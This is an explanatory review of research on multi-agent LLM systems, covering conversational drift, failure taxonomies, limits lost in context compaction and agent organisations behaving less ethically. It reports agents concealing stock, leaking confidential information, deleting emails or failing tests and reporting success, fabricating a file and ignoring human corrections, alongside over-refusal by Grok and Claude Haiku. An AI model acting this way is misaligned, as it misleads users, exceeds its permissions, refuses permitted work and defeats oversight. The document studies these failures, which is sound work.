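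The direction in which a conversation drifts may come from the model's trained character. Astral Codex Ten suggests that Claude became "kind of a hippie" because Anthropic trained it to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious. A slight interest in consciousness might go unnoticed in ordinary chats but dominate a conversation when both speakers share it. Copies of different generations of Claude favoured different topics when given similar freedom, which supports this explanation.

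Claude's character cannot be the whole explanation, though, because models from three other companies reached the same phases. Those models may have been trained to be similarly warm and open, or may have learned from text written by or about Claude, but neither study tests this. Researchers could let versions of one model from several stages of training each talk to themselves, to see when the pattern appears.

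The third explanation is that the models had nothing to do and no way to end the conversation. When Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 end conversations with itself, it did so around turn 7 on average. The experiments kept models talking for 20 to 60 messages, so some of the strangest material may be what they produce after a conversation would naturally have ended. Mythos Preview's loops about being unable to conclude look like a direct result of having no way to stop.

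The best evidence on whether the lack of a task matters comes from Lopez-Sola and colleagues. All five of DeepSeek's ordinary dialogues reached the spiritual phases. The researchers then ran three dialogues with the same prompt, including its promise of complete freedom, but replaced "Hello!" with an arithmetic problem. None of the three reached those phases. Neither did two other dialogues, one in which the prompt made DeepSeek a tax accountant and one in which it made DeepSeek an accountant who helps clients evade taxes.

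Three of the seven models that Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested mostly did not reach the spiritual state, and changing the opening message was enough to keep DeepSeek from reaching it. These results count against their suggestion that the state reflects the dynamics of dialogue itself and not a particular model or prompt. The usual prompt may even have made the state more likely, since being an AI is an obvious first topic for two speakers who know only that they are both AI agents.

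On this evidence, the models' character probably sets the direction of the conversation, repetition reinforces that direction, and the lack of a task or a way to exit gives the drift time to grow. The evidence about tasks is promising but covers only a few dialogues with one model, and Anthropic's 13% figure shows that a task does not always prevent the pattern.

### Agents with work to do

Two agents booking a hotel room have a goal, a closing phrase and usually a turn limit, so they are unlikely to end up exchanging spirals. The decline in disagreement could matter more. If a developer pairs an agent that writes reports with one that criticises them, the critic is useful only while it keeps objecting, and in the debates, objections became rarer as the conversation went on. But a critic that can consult sources or test results gets new reasons to object, which the debaters did not. Neither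 study measured whether this kind of drift made any work worse, which is a separate question from whether working agents keep to their goals.

A harness could stop a conversation when messages become too similar, but this would catch only some loops. In the debates, word overlap between consecutive turns (where 1 means identical wording) levelled off at about 0.67 to 0.85 for GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, but reached only about 0.2 for Grok and Claude. Claude can spend many turns discussing why a conversation is stuck without repeating its sentences.

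Newer and stronger models may behave differently. Most of the models in both studies were small or inexpensive. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave questionnaires to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but did not run either model in conversation with a copy of itself.

An open-ended conversation can also affect the next task if it stays in the context. In a fresh context, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 42 questions in a survey of philosophical and social beliefs. With one of its own dialogues in the context, it declined all 42, on the grounds that the conversation had established how uncertain it was about its own nature.

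The effect can also be useful. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that several models gave safe responses to harmful requests more often after a dialogue. The gains were larger after spiritual dialogues, but the spiritual and non-spiritual dialogues came mostly from different models, and an arithmetic dialogue also made DeepSeek safer. Gemini and DeepSeek did not become more likely to refuse harmless requests, but Grok refused about six times as many as before, whether or not its conversation had turned spiritual.

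## Why do teams of agents fail at shared tasks?

When a team of agents writes a program or answers a question, someone can check the result, which isn't possible with an open-ended chat. The results are often disappointing. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out that teams often gain very little over a single agent on popular benchmarks. To find out why, they collected transcripts of teams and classified what went wrong in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*

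### Fourteen types of failure

The classification is based on a close reading of 150 transcripts. Annotators labelled the same transcripts separately, compared their labels and revised the definitions until their agreement reached an average kappa of 0.88. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled all 1,642 transcripts from seven systems, including MetaGPT. Its labels agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.77.

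The shares below come from the third version of the paper, from October 2025.

| Group | Type of failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating steps already done | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Not following the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8% |
| | Not following the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.35%) | Acting against its own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
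| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Checking the work (23.5%) | Incorrect checks | 9.1% |
| | Missing or incomplete checks | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

The shares add up to 100%, so each is a proportion of all the failures found, not of the transcripts. One transcript can contain several failures. Older figures still circulate. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), for example, gives 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30% for the three groups. These match the figures in an earlier version, which was based on just over 200 transcripts. The first version covered only five systems.

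One failure combines two of the types that concern grounding. A supervisor agent asked a phone agent to fetch contact details from a simulated phone app, and gave it an email address as the username. The phone agent read in the app's documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but it didn't tell the supervisor and tried to log in with the email address anyway. When the login failed, the supervisor didn't ask what the app required. After several more attempts, the supervisor marked the task as failed.

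The phone agent withheld information and the supervisor failed to ask for clarification. One message about the username would probably have repaired the misunderstanding. If the phone agent had sent that message and the supervisor had carried on as before, the failure would instead have been that the supervisor ignored another agent's input.

Teams can fail because weak checks give agents too little feedback on their work. ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company, produced a chess program that compiled but had faults when it ran. The agents had checked that the code was valid, but not that it followed the rules of chess.

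The "inter-agent misalignment" group covers more than misunderstandings. Its most common type is an agent acting against its own stated reasoning, which can happen without a partner. Failing to ask for clarification, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input together make up only 9.55% of all failures, while missing and incorrect checks make up 17.3%. A misunderstanding can also cause a failure that is counted in another group, for instance when an agent repeats a step because it doesn't know that its partner has already done it.

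### How debates go wrong

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied how one failure leads to another in debates, where several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and then answer again. They ran 7,300 debates on subjects such as medicine, finance, ethics and programming, using open-weight models from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS-120B. Of the debates, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those had lasted more than one round.

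Language models sorted the errors in these 3,211 debates into six broad categories with narrower types under them. Three people who had not seen the categories described what went wrong in a sample of 200, and 93.4% of the errors they described fitted one of the narrower types.

For comparison, a model that was not shown the outcomes labelled at least one error in 91.2% of 500 debates that had ended correctly.

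| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Failure to recover from an error | 37% | 94% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong view of the question | 8% | 60% |

Agents in successful debates made as many reasoning mistakes as agents in failed ones, but they corrected them. This difference is partly true by definition, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer must have left some mistake uncorrected. The labelling may also have exaggerated the difference, since the labels for failed debates drew on summaries of how each had failed. But a labeller that was simply harsher on failed debates should have marked more reasoning mistakes in them too.

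Individual mistakes often became shared ones in the second round, when agents first responded to each other's answers. After agreeing too early, agents ignored a tool's result in 11.6% of debates, 2.79 times the rate of about 4% at the same stage of debates without an early agreement. Pitre and colleagues caution that such sequences do not prove that one error caused the other.

In debates between agents studied by Pitre and colleagues, the answer that most agents started with usually won. When that answer was wrong, the group ended with the right one only about a third of the time. A correct minority lost in 13.5% of all debates and won in 5.8%. Even so, the figures imply that debating did more good than harm in five of the six subjects reported. Across all six, the majority was right at the start in about 39% of debates, and the final answer was right in about 56%. The exception was ethics,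 where accuracy fell from 70.5% to 61.5%.

Some of these errors can be predicted. Pitre and colleagues trained a small statistical model to predict, after each round, whether a particular error would begin in the next round. The model used only patterns such as how often agents changed their answers and how confident they claimed to be, not the text of their messages. In a test on 304 debates, about 44% of which had an early agreement, it predicted 69% of those agreements, and 60% of its warnings were right.

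The share of errors caught was between 69% and 74% for the three errors tested, although the paper's introduction calls it "very high". A simple rule that warned whenever agents disagreed caught 97% of early agreements, though fewer than half of its warnings were right. The test measured only the predictions. Whether a warning would help depends on what the system does next, such as checking the evidence again.

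### Agents that work for different organisations

In both studies, the agents worked for the same person and had no reason to hide anything. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. It collects more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, from legal work and customer records to auctions and contract negotiations. The agents' interests sometimes matched and sometimes conflicted. Shekkizhar also led the study of echoing.

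Each agent ran in a sealed environment with its own documents, tools and passwords. It could look up other agents in a directory and message them, but could not open their files. The models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, all from 2026, so these results are much more current than those of Cemri and colleagues.

Programs and language models tagged the runs, and people checked the most important tags. This produced 20 types of failure in four groups.

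| Group | Number of types | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding partners and handing over work | 5 | An agent never contacts a partner that has a document it needs |
| Grounding and consistent records | 5 | An agent submits its report before its partners have replied |
| Verification | 4 | An agent notices a contradiction but acts as if it hadn't |
| Conduct | 6 | An agent reveals its client's spending limit to the seller |

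Shekkizhar and colleagues claim to show which failures occur, but not how often they occur. Each company's models ran in only one harness, so the experiment cannot fully separate the model's effect from the effect of the software around it.

Agents often contacted a partner only if the task named the documents that the partner held. In one legal task, the leading agent had to review a loan's fee letter but did not have the commitment letter that went with it. Another agent listed in the directory had the commitment letter, but the leading agent contacted none of its three partners. Its report said the document was "not available for review", which a client would probably take to mean that somebody had looked for it.

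A team can also stop searching because one agent makes a false report. One team relied on its only agent with web access to answer a question about the 2026 World Cup final. That agent found its built-in browsing tool blocked and reported that it could not get online. It never tried the command line, which would have worked. In another run, an agent in the same position used it and found that Spain had beaten Argentina 1–0.

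No agent in the collection went back to a source unprompted to check a partner's factual claim, though some repeated their partners' calculations. Automatic tagging could have missed an exception, but such source checks must have been very rare.

Even an agent that notices a problem may not act on it. In one run, a shopper's agent wanted eight tents by 26 September. The merchant's agent concealed that the shop had 40 in its warehouse, saying that only two display tents were left and that the other six depended on a factory delivery in 18 days. The shopper's agent found a carton of the same tents listed on the shop's shipping board for dispatch on 11 September. It told the merchant's agent that this did "not add up", asked how many tents were in the warehouse, and asked it not to close the matter yet.

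The merchant's agent refused to disclose its stock and repeated that two tents were left. The shopper's agent then recorded that it had bought nothing, although the shop could have supplied all eight tents in time. Both agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The shopper's agent had done much of what research on grounding recommends. It noticed that a reply did not fit, explained why and asked for the missing fact. This did not help because its partner had a reason not to answer. İnan and colleagues' proposals for better dialogue assume good faith, which was missing here.

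A correct final result can also hide such failures. In a dispute over poor service, both sides' agents recorded the same $24,000 settlement and passed all ten outcome checks. But the supplier's agent had revealed the confidential cause of the fault, and scored only 4 out of 10 for its conduct. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore recommend judging each agent separately, by how well it served the person or company it worked for.

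### When every agent is right

A team can also fail when no agent has made an identifiable mistake. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) describes a team with a planner, an executor and a verifier that may run at most 20 commands in total. If the planner runs 6 commands to inspect the files, the executor runs 10 to do the work and the verifier runs 8 to test it, the team has run 24 and broken the limit. Yet each command had a good reason, and no agent came close to 20 on its own.

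In Heng's test of this task, the team exceeded its 20-command limit in all five runs, typically using about three times as many commands as allowed. When the agents could see a running total, they still went over in four of five runs. They never went over when the harness counted the commands and refused the 21st.

The last result was guaranteed because the harness refused any command after the 20th. The more important result is that the running total made so little difference, although five runs is a small sample. Agents can know about a shared limit and still fail to keep to it. In the negotiation game, they also broke their commitments even when told about each other's projects.

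Heng also gives a condition for when talking cannot help at all. Suppose several situations, *x₁*, *x₂* and so on, look exactly the same to the agents, and let *C*(*x*) be the set of actions that are right in situation *x*. The agents can be sure of acting correctly only if:

*C*(*x₁*) ∩ *C*(*x₂*) ∩ … ≠ ∅

To be sure of success, the agents need at least one action that is right in every situation they cannot tell apart. If there are *k* such situations and no action is right in more than one, the best guess succeeds with probability 1/*k*.

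In the hotel example, if the agents have no clue which of two weeks the customer meant by "Friday", they have a one in two chance of booking the right day, however long they talk, unless they ask the customer. In the meeting example, one agent may know which time zone its client meant by "2 PM", so asking that agent could settle it.

Heng gave a language model 40 tasks about a setting that three teams had repeatedly changed and changed back. The model could not see the last change, so the setting could have any of three values. It answered 12 to 17 tasks correctly, whether it reasoned for longer, worked with reviewers or took a majority vote. Guessing would give about 13 correct answers. Given one sentence stating the last change, the model answered all 40 correctly.

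The theorem is close to common sense, and Heng traces the idea to older research on robots and computer networks. It is useful for separating failures that a better conversation could prevent from those that need new information or a program that enforces a shared limit.

### Would a single agent do better?

A single agent doesn't have to coordinate its command budget with anyone or use computation on conversation, so a fair comparison has to give it as much computation as the team. Three agents that debate for three rounds write nine answers, so a single agent should also get nine attempts, with some method for choosing the best.

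In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, conclude from earlier research that the simpler method usually wins when cost and computing are equal.

Ishfaq and Melo cite studies in which picking the best of several attempts by one agent often matched or beat a team with the same budget. They also cite a simple fixed procedure for repairing software that was among the best open-source methods on one benchmark, at a lower cost. They ran no such comparison themselves.

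The debating groups improved on their first answers, from 39% to 56%, but a single agent that answered several times and checked its own work might have improved as much. Increasing the number of debating agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and in 180 contract negotiations run by Shekkizhar and colleagues, teams of four agents scored lower than teams of two.

Pairs of agents have sometimes done better than one, as two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on constraint puzzles, but two agents in conversation usually use more computing than one. Some tasks also can't be given to a single agent. A buyer and a seller will not both tell the same agent their price limits, and a law firm cannot give its clients' confidential documents to another firm's agent. The evidence favours trying a single agent first when it could do the work alone.

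### Do better prompts or stronger models help?

Cemri and colleagues tested two changes to ChatDev, using GPT-4o and 32 programming tasks. Clearer role instructions, which stopped junior agents from ending a discussion on their own, raised the success rate from 25% (8 tasks) to 34.4% (11 tasks). A new workflow, in which the team kept revising until a senior agent confirmed that the team had dealt with every review, raised it to 40.6% (13 tasks). The team still failed 19 tasks with the new workflow.

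The gains were smaller for another system, AG2, which already solved about 85% of the school mathematics problems it was given. With GPT-4, a better prompt raised this to about 90%, but a new arrangement of agents made no significant difference. The new arrangement did help with GPT-4o. So better design removes some failures, but the same change does not help equally in every case.

In the debates, failures on two sets of questions that require several facts fell from 74.6% to 36.4% when agents could look up documents. Giving agents explicit roles had no detectable effect. Putting one agent in charge made the group change its answer less often but did not make it more accurate.

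Stronger models have removed some failures. For example, two copies of GPT-5 could solve mazes that weaker pairs could not. But in the runs with Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, some agents still didn't ask for documents, submitted reports too early or accepted false claims. These failures may have become rarer, but the study was not designed to measure that.

Some failures of older teams had little to do with communication or judgement. *MASLab* (2025) examined the errors of one system running on Qwen 2.5 14B, a small model. On a set of mathematics problems, 57% of its failures occurred because the model did not write its output in the format the software required. A stronger model could avoid many of these errors without understanding its partners any better.

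### Does a label show the cause?

To turn real misunderstandings into training exercises, Ishfaq and Melo searched the transcripts labelled as inter-agent misalignment in Cemri and colleagues' collection. They wanted cases where one agent clearly failed to take account of what another knew, believed or intended, and where the transcript showed what it should have done instead. Only 39 of 242 transcripts qualified. They had already excluded another 258 because the "partner" was a program that only ran code.

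In one of the 39 transcripts, a coding agent entered the time of a daily job in hours and minutes in a field that accepts only a whole number from 0 to 23. The testing agent tested the schedule without checking that field. The cause was unclear in other transcripts, including all 13 examined from ChatDev. In those 13, a software setting for graphical interfaces could often also explain why an agent had apparently ignored a requirement.

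The criteria were strict, so a transcript could contain a misunderstanding without meeting them. But the same label covers different problems. With MetaGPT, 28 of the 53 transcripts from GPT-4o met the criteria, compared with 4 of the 47 from Claude.

Cemri et al. and Pitre et al. both found error labels in runs that succeeded too, so an error in a failed run may not have caused the failure. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) describes transcripts with a known root cause as "extremely scarce".

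A better test would be to change one message and rerun the rest. For the phone app, researchers could restart the run just after the phone agent read the documentation and insert a message telling the supervisor that the username must be a phone number. They would have to repeat this many times, with and without the message, because a model can respond differently each time. If the login usually succeeded with the message but not without it, the missing message was a cause of the failure. If the supervisor kept sending the email address despite the message, supplying the information was not enough.

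## Do goals and limits survive as agents pass work on?

In the phone app example, one agent knew that the username had to be a phone number but didn't tell its supervisor. The login failed, which showed that something was wrong. When a limit is lost, there may be no such sign. An agent that no longer has the instruction "ask before you delete anything" can still finish the job, perhaps faster, and the result may look like a success.

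In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) use the term "constraint drift" for safety rules losing their force while agents work, even if the rules were clearly stated at the start. They consider a rule in force if the agent has it when it acts, the rule is tied to the permission the agent is acting under, a program or person can check the action against it, and the records later show why the system allowed the action.

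Their main example is a team of coding agents repairing a login system. The user's instruction is "do not delete outside auth", where "auth" is the folder that holds the login code. After one or two summaries, a later agent receives "clean up irrelevant files". The prohibition has become a request to delete files, with no limit on where, and the agent has to decide which files are irrelevant. It could follow this instruction by removing old files from the payments folder, which the user had forbidden.

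Li and colleagues made up this example as an illustration and do not report a run in which it happened. Other studies from 2026 have measured how often summaries lose limits.

### Limits that disappear from summaries

When a conversation outgrows an agent's context, the harness commonly has a model summarise the work so far, deletes the conversation and continues from the summary, which developers call context compaction. *RECAP* (2026) prints a prompt for a concise "handoff summary for another agent" covering progress, important constraints and next steps. The harness then keeps the original task prompt, the summary and the latest step. A limit in the original prompt therefore survives word for word, but one the user added later survives only if the summary includes it.

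Summaries often leave such limits out. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), agents had to follow three rules during long tasks. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. The goal and the agent's progress survived because the agent could reread its files, but the rules existed only in the context. For two models with very long contexts, compacting earlier or later made no meaningful difference to task performance, so a developer who looked only at completed tasks would not notice the missing rules.

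*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tested whether users' limits on how an agent works survive when the harness compacts the conversation into a summary. In its opening example, the user asks the agent to continue after compaction, and the agent deletes ten emails without approval. In tests with instructions from real coding work, no summarising method kept more than 28.6% of the limits.

Losing the text of a limit matters only if it changes how agents behave. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested this by giving five models the full context, a summary that kept the limits, or a summary that omitted them. By the study's measure, the models never lost control with the full context or the summary that kept the limits, but they lost control in 87% of runs with the summary that omitted them. The four areas of work tested were chosen because they had produced many failures, so the 87% figure does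 not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. The results do show that shortening the context is safe enough in these tasks as long as the limits are kept.

*Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this loss from instructions fading in a long context, which is one suspected reason agents lose their roles. A stronger model may be better at following a rule buried in a long conversation, but no model can follow a rule that the harness has deleted.

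Long-term memory systems can also store a claim without the conditions on its use, which *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls authority collapse. For example, if a customer gives an address for one delivery only and the system stores just the address, a later agent could use it for advertising, with no record of the restriction. According to research cited in that paper, conditions were lost in this way in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model.

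### Five modes of constraint drift

Summaries and memory are only one place where a limit can weaken. Li and colleagues distinguish five modes, each with an example from coding.

| Mode | Where it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memory drift | Summaries and stored notes | "Do not delete outside auth" becomes "clean up irrelevant files" |
| Authority drift | Delegation | Permission to inspect files becomes permission to edit the live system's settings |
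| Information-flow drift | Messages and tools | A secret access key ends up in a message between agents |
| Accountability drift | Logs | A log records a deletion but not what authorised it |
| Utility-induced drift | Pressure to succeed | An agent deletes a failing test, then reports success |

The modes can overlap. For instance, a summary might drop the words "read only", so the next agent assumes it may edit. The last mode can also occur with a single agent, which can delete a test it cannot pass.

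Li and colleagues reanalysed 4,979 recorded runs from AgentLeak, a test of whether teams of agents reveal private information in healthcare, finance, law and business. They calculated how often forbidden information would have appeared in each place under different checks.

| | No check | Check on the final answer only | Check on every message and memory entry as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 27.2% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
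| Messages between agents | 68.8% | 68.8% | 3.3% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% | 46.7% | 2.7% |
| Anywhere | 68.9% | 68.8% | 5.7% |

Private information passed between agents in more than two-thirds of the runs, but checking only the final answer would have made the runs look safe. This is a strong argument for checking internal messages.

The analysis by Li and colleagues is weaker evidence of drift. The figures show that private information reached places where it didn't belong, but not that agents followed a rule more closely at the start of a run than at the end. An agent that ignored the rule from its first message would produce the same figures. The analysis measures only information flow and accountability, not the other three modes. Li and colleagues also applied the checks to old recordings, so no agent had to continue without the information that a check had removed.

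### An invented mailing list

A limit weakens when information drops out of the record, but a team can also go wrong when false information gets in. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes shared-understanding drift. Agents that work in the same environment keep adapting to one another until their terms, habits and records no longer match the facts or the task a person set, even though each agent may reason correctly from the information it has.

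The report's example comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93" instead of saying that the list didn't exist.

Every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list was real. The four agents searched for it over four days, and Claude Opus tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox. People repeatedly told them that the list did not exist. Each agent spent more than eight hours on the search before a person ended it.

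The household robots that agreed their kettle was in the entryway made much the same mistake, but they relied on messages. A file can mislead even an agent that never saw the original claim. Reid and colleagues attribute the agents' resistance to correction to shared files and persistent memory. People corrected the agents in the chat, but the file was still there for the next agent to find.

This single case, with models from 2025, doesn't show how often such drift occurs. But the group already contained a mix of models, which is evidence against relying on such a mix for protection. Reid and colleagues also cite a study by Barrak of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan in the first step was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. This supports the idea that errors pass from one agent to the next, but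 not that they become entrenched as shared beliefs.

If false or outdated records are the problem, deleting them should help. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test that supports this. When facts changed over time, agents whose memory only gained entries did worse than agents with no memory. A memory that withdrew contradicted entries stayed accurate.

### When a subgoal takes over

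A team can drift from its purpose even when its records are accurate and all its limits are intact. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. In one example, an agent has to identify an actress from a film and then find out something else about her. Its first search identifies her, but it makes three more searches about the same film instead of looking for the other fact.

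Dividing work among agents can make this more likely, because each agent receives a subgoal as its whole job. In another example, some agents search for an answer and a verifier checks it. The searchers deliver a correct answer, but the verifier keeps rejecting it and asking for revisions. Rejecting anything doubtful is a reasonable aim for a verifier, but here it prevents the team from answering the question.

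More checking, the usual advice after failures like ChatDev's faulty chess program, can also cause failures, as the over-strict verifier did. Telling an added checker the whole team's goal may matter as much as telling it to be careful.

### Are organisations of agents less ethical?

Developers also train limits into a model, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests. In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), Shen, Zhu and colleagues tested whether those limits hold when several copies of a model divide up a task. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which made most of the models they tested.

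The experiment had 12 tasks. Ten were requests to an imaginary consulting firm, based on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies for conduct such as unlawful lending, misleading drug sales and emissions cheating. The agents had roles such as research director, cost specialist and web search intern, and they communicated by email until one of them wrote a proposal. For comparison, a single agent received the same request and a list of roles, and simulated the discussion itself.

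A software team did the other two tasks, with a project manager dividing the work among coding agents. For one task, the team built a news recommender from articles that included fake news. For the other, it built a system to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A single coding agent also did the same tasks, with more rounds of work.

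Seven language models from different companies graded each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics. Programs measured the software's results. They scored the recommender on views for business success and on the share of fake articles for ethics, and the hospital system on cost per patient and the share of sepsis cases missed. Shen, Zhu and colleagues ran each consulting task 15 times and each software task 50 times, and converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

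The table shows how much higher or lower the organisation scored than the single agent.

| Tasks | Business, Claude Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Claude Opus 4.1 | Business, Claude Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommender | +0.087 | −0.142 | Gap about the same | Gap about the same |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

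With Opus 4.1, the effects on the consulting tasks were very large. In one task, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25%. It said lower-income households and some minority communities brought in 3.2 times as much revenue per dollar lent, because they often refinanced or paid late. One agent working alone refused to help exploit these customers and proposed fairer loans and financial education. It scored 2 out of 7 for business and 7 for ethics. An organisation of agents proposed targeting postcodes with household incomes under $45,000, and added paperwork to defend the plan to regulators. It scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

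"More effective" here depends on how the tasks were scored. The business graders were told to mark a proposal down if it turned to a "more generic or ethical problem" than the one the client posed, so a refusal lost points for business and gained them for ethics. In the news task, the researchers gave fake articles more views on average, so the task rewarded spreading misinformation by design. The experiment shows that organisations went further towards fulfilling a harmful request, but not that they are better at business in general.

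Refusals don't explain the whole ethics gap. On the original seven-point scale, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than organisations on the consulting tasks, and 2.27 points higher when Shen, Zhu and colleagues left refusals out. People also rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and organisations 0.38. The gap was wider when models rated the same proposals (0.85 and 0.42). Only one person rated each proposal, so it isn't clear how closely people would agree.

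The result depends heavily on the model. With Opus 4.5, released three months after Opus 4.1, the gap almost disappeared on the consulting and sepsis tasks. Shen, Zhu and colleagues suspect the reason was extra safety training for agents, but did not test this. On the news task, the gap remained because Opus 4.5 behaved more ethically both alone and in a team.

The researchers found no such gap in the consulting tasks for the two OpenAI models they tested. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both when working alone and in an organisation, and GPT-5 mini often failed to send its emails in the right format. For Claude Sonnet 4, the main text reports gaps as large as those for Opus 4.1, but according to the appendix, business scores were similar unless the researchers had told the agents to ignore ethics. The paper's title is therefore too general. The clearest evidence comes from one model released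 in August 2025, and the study includes no models from 2026.

### Why a divided task can lose its ethics

Shen, Zhu and colleagues propose several causes, based mainly on reading transcripts. The first is the division of work. An agent that only forecasts revenue or searches the web may never consider whom the plan would hurt, whereas a single agent sees the whole request.

The second is poor coordination. Some agents raised ethical concerns, but others ignored their emails. When an agent refused to take part, the others stopped writing to it and passed their work to agents that cooperated. The agent that wrote the proposal then received little from those that had objected. A refusal ends the task when an agent works alone, but in these organisations the others could continue without the agent that refused.

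A third cause is helpfulness towards other agents. When one agent suggested something unethical, others tended to keep the suggestion and add warnings or a compliance step. This resembles the way debating agents came to agree with each other, except that here the agents expressed their objections as caveats.

One run of the news task shows the first two causes in the team's code. The documentation said that the recommender should minimise misinformation, but another agent had written this ranking rule:

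priority = 0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

Suppose two hypothetical articles both have a confidence of 0.8. One has a misinformation score of 0.9, which gives it a priority of 0.63 + 0.24 = 0.87. The other has a score of 0.1 and a priority of 0.07 + 0.24 = 0.31. The system therefore ranks the article that is more likely to be fake first. Fake articles made up 88% of its top 50 and brought 4.1 million views. A single agent's system, which lowered an article's rank for suspected misinformation, brought 2.7 million views, and 20% of the articles it recommended were fake.

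The team may have misunderstood a word rather than preferred views to honesty. The rule would make sense for a list of articles that a fact-checker should look at first. One agent may have meant "priority" in that sense, while the rest of the program used it to recommend articles. The published extract isn't enough to tell.

Across 90 consulting firms with 3 to 16 agents, the shape of the organisation, such as a hierarchy, made little difference to the scores. The share of agents instructed to ignore ethics had a larger effect. A weakness of the comparison with a single agent is that the organisation worked through many rounds of email, while the single consultant simulated its discussion before writing. Some of the difference may therefore come from the amount of work rather than from dividing it.

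### The figure of 73 interactions

People often cite *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) for the claim that agents begin to drift after a median of 73 interactions. That figure comes from a simulation of 847 workflows, and the paper contains no measurements from deployed agents.

Rath's Agent Stability Index combines 12 measures in four groups:

index = 0.30*R* + 0.25*T* + 0.25*C* + 0.20*B*

*R* is the consistency of an agent's responses, *T* is its use of tools, and *C* is its coordination with other agents. *B* is its behavioural boundaries, which include the length of its output, new kinds of error and how often people have to step in. Each is the average of three measures on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means no change from the first 20 interactions. If *R*, *T*, *C* and *B* were 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, the index would be 0.27 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.14 = 0.81.

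The simulated index took a median of 73 interactions to fall below 0.85. Elsewhere, Rath counts drift only when the index stays below 0.75 for three measurement periods in a row. The popular figure of 73 therefore marks a mild change, even within the simulation.

Rath modelled the workflows on the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but does not give the rules that made the simulated agents change. Without those rules, nobody can tell whether the figure of 73 reflects anything known about the models or just the assumptions of the simulation. The same is true of the drop in task success from 87.3% to 50.6% and of the remedies that supposedly reduced drift by 52% to 82%. The paper's tests of statistical significance don't help, because a simulation can produce as many workflows as its author wants.

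The paper's wording may have misled readers. Its abstract and methods say the work is a simulation, but its discussion refers to data from "enterprise applications in financial services" and to 18-month observation windows. Researchers could still calculate the index from real logs, but they would also have to check whether the agents' work had got worse, since an agent that changes its tools or writes shorter messages may have improved.

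### Remedies with measured effects

Several tests compare agents with and without a remedy, or estimate its effect from recorded runs.

| Remedy | Result | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Store the user's limits separately from the summary | Over 90% of limits kept, and agents obeyed them 93.4–96.3% of the time | Three controlled scenarios |
| Keep all limits in the summary | Loss of control in 0% of runs, compared with 87% without them | The researchers supplied a faithful summary |
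| Label each memory with the authority behind it | No more unauthorised actions from lost conditions | One study, reported second-hand |
| Check messages and memory for private information | Leaks fell from 68.9% to 5.7% of runs | Recorded runs only |
| Put a trained supervisor at every hand-off | Answers improved by 5.34 points | Small models answering search questions |

Restating limits has the best support. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, a separate model extracts the user's limits, and the harness keeps them apart from the summary, so later summaries cannot reword them. The hidden role reminders that slowed persona drift work similarly, because the harness supplies the text and the agent does not have to remember it. Most of this evidence concerns one agent continuing its own work from a summary. A hand-off to a different agent poses the same problem, but the new agent may also have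 instructions that conflict with the limit.

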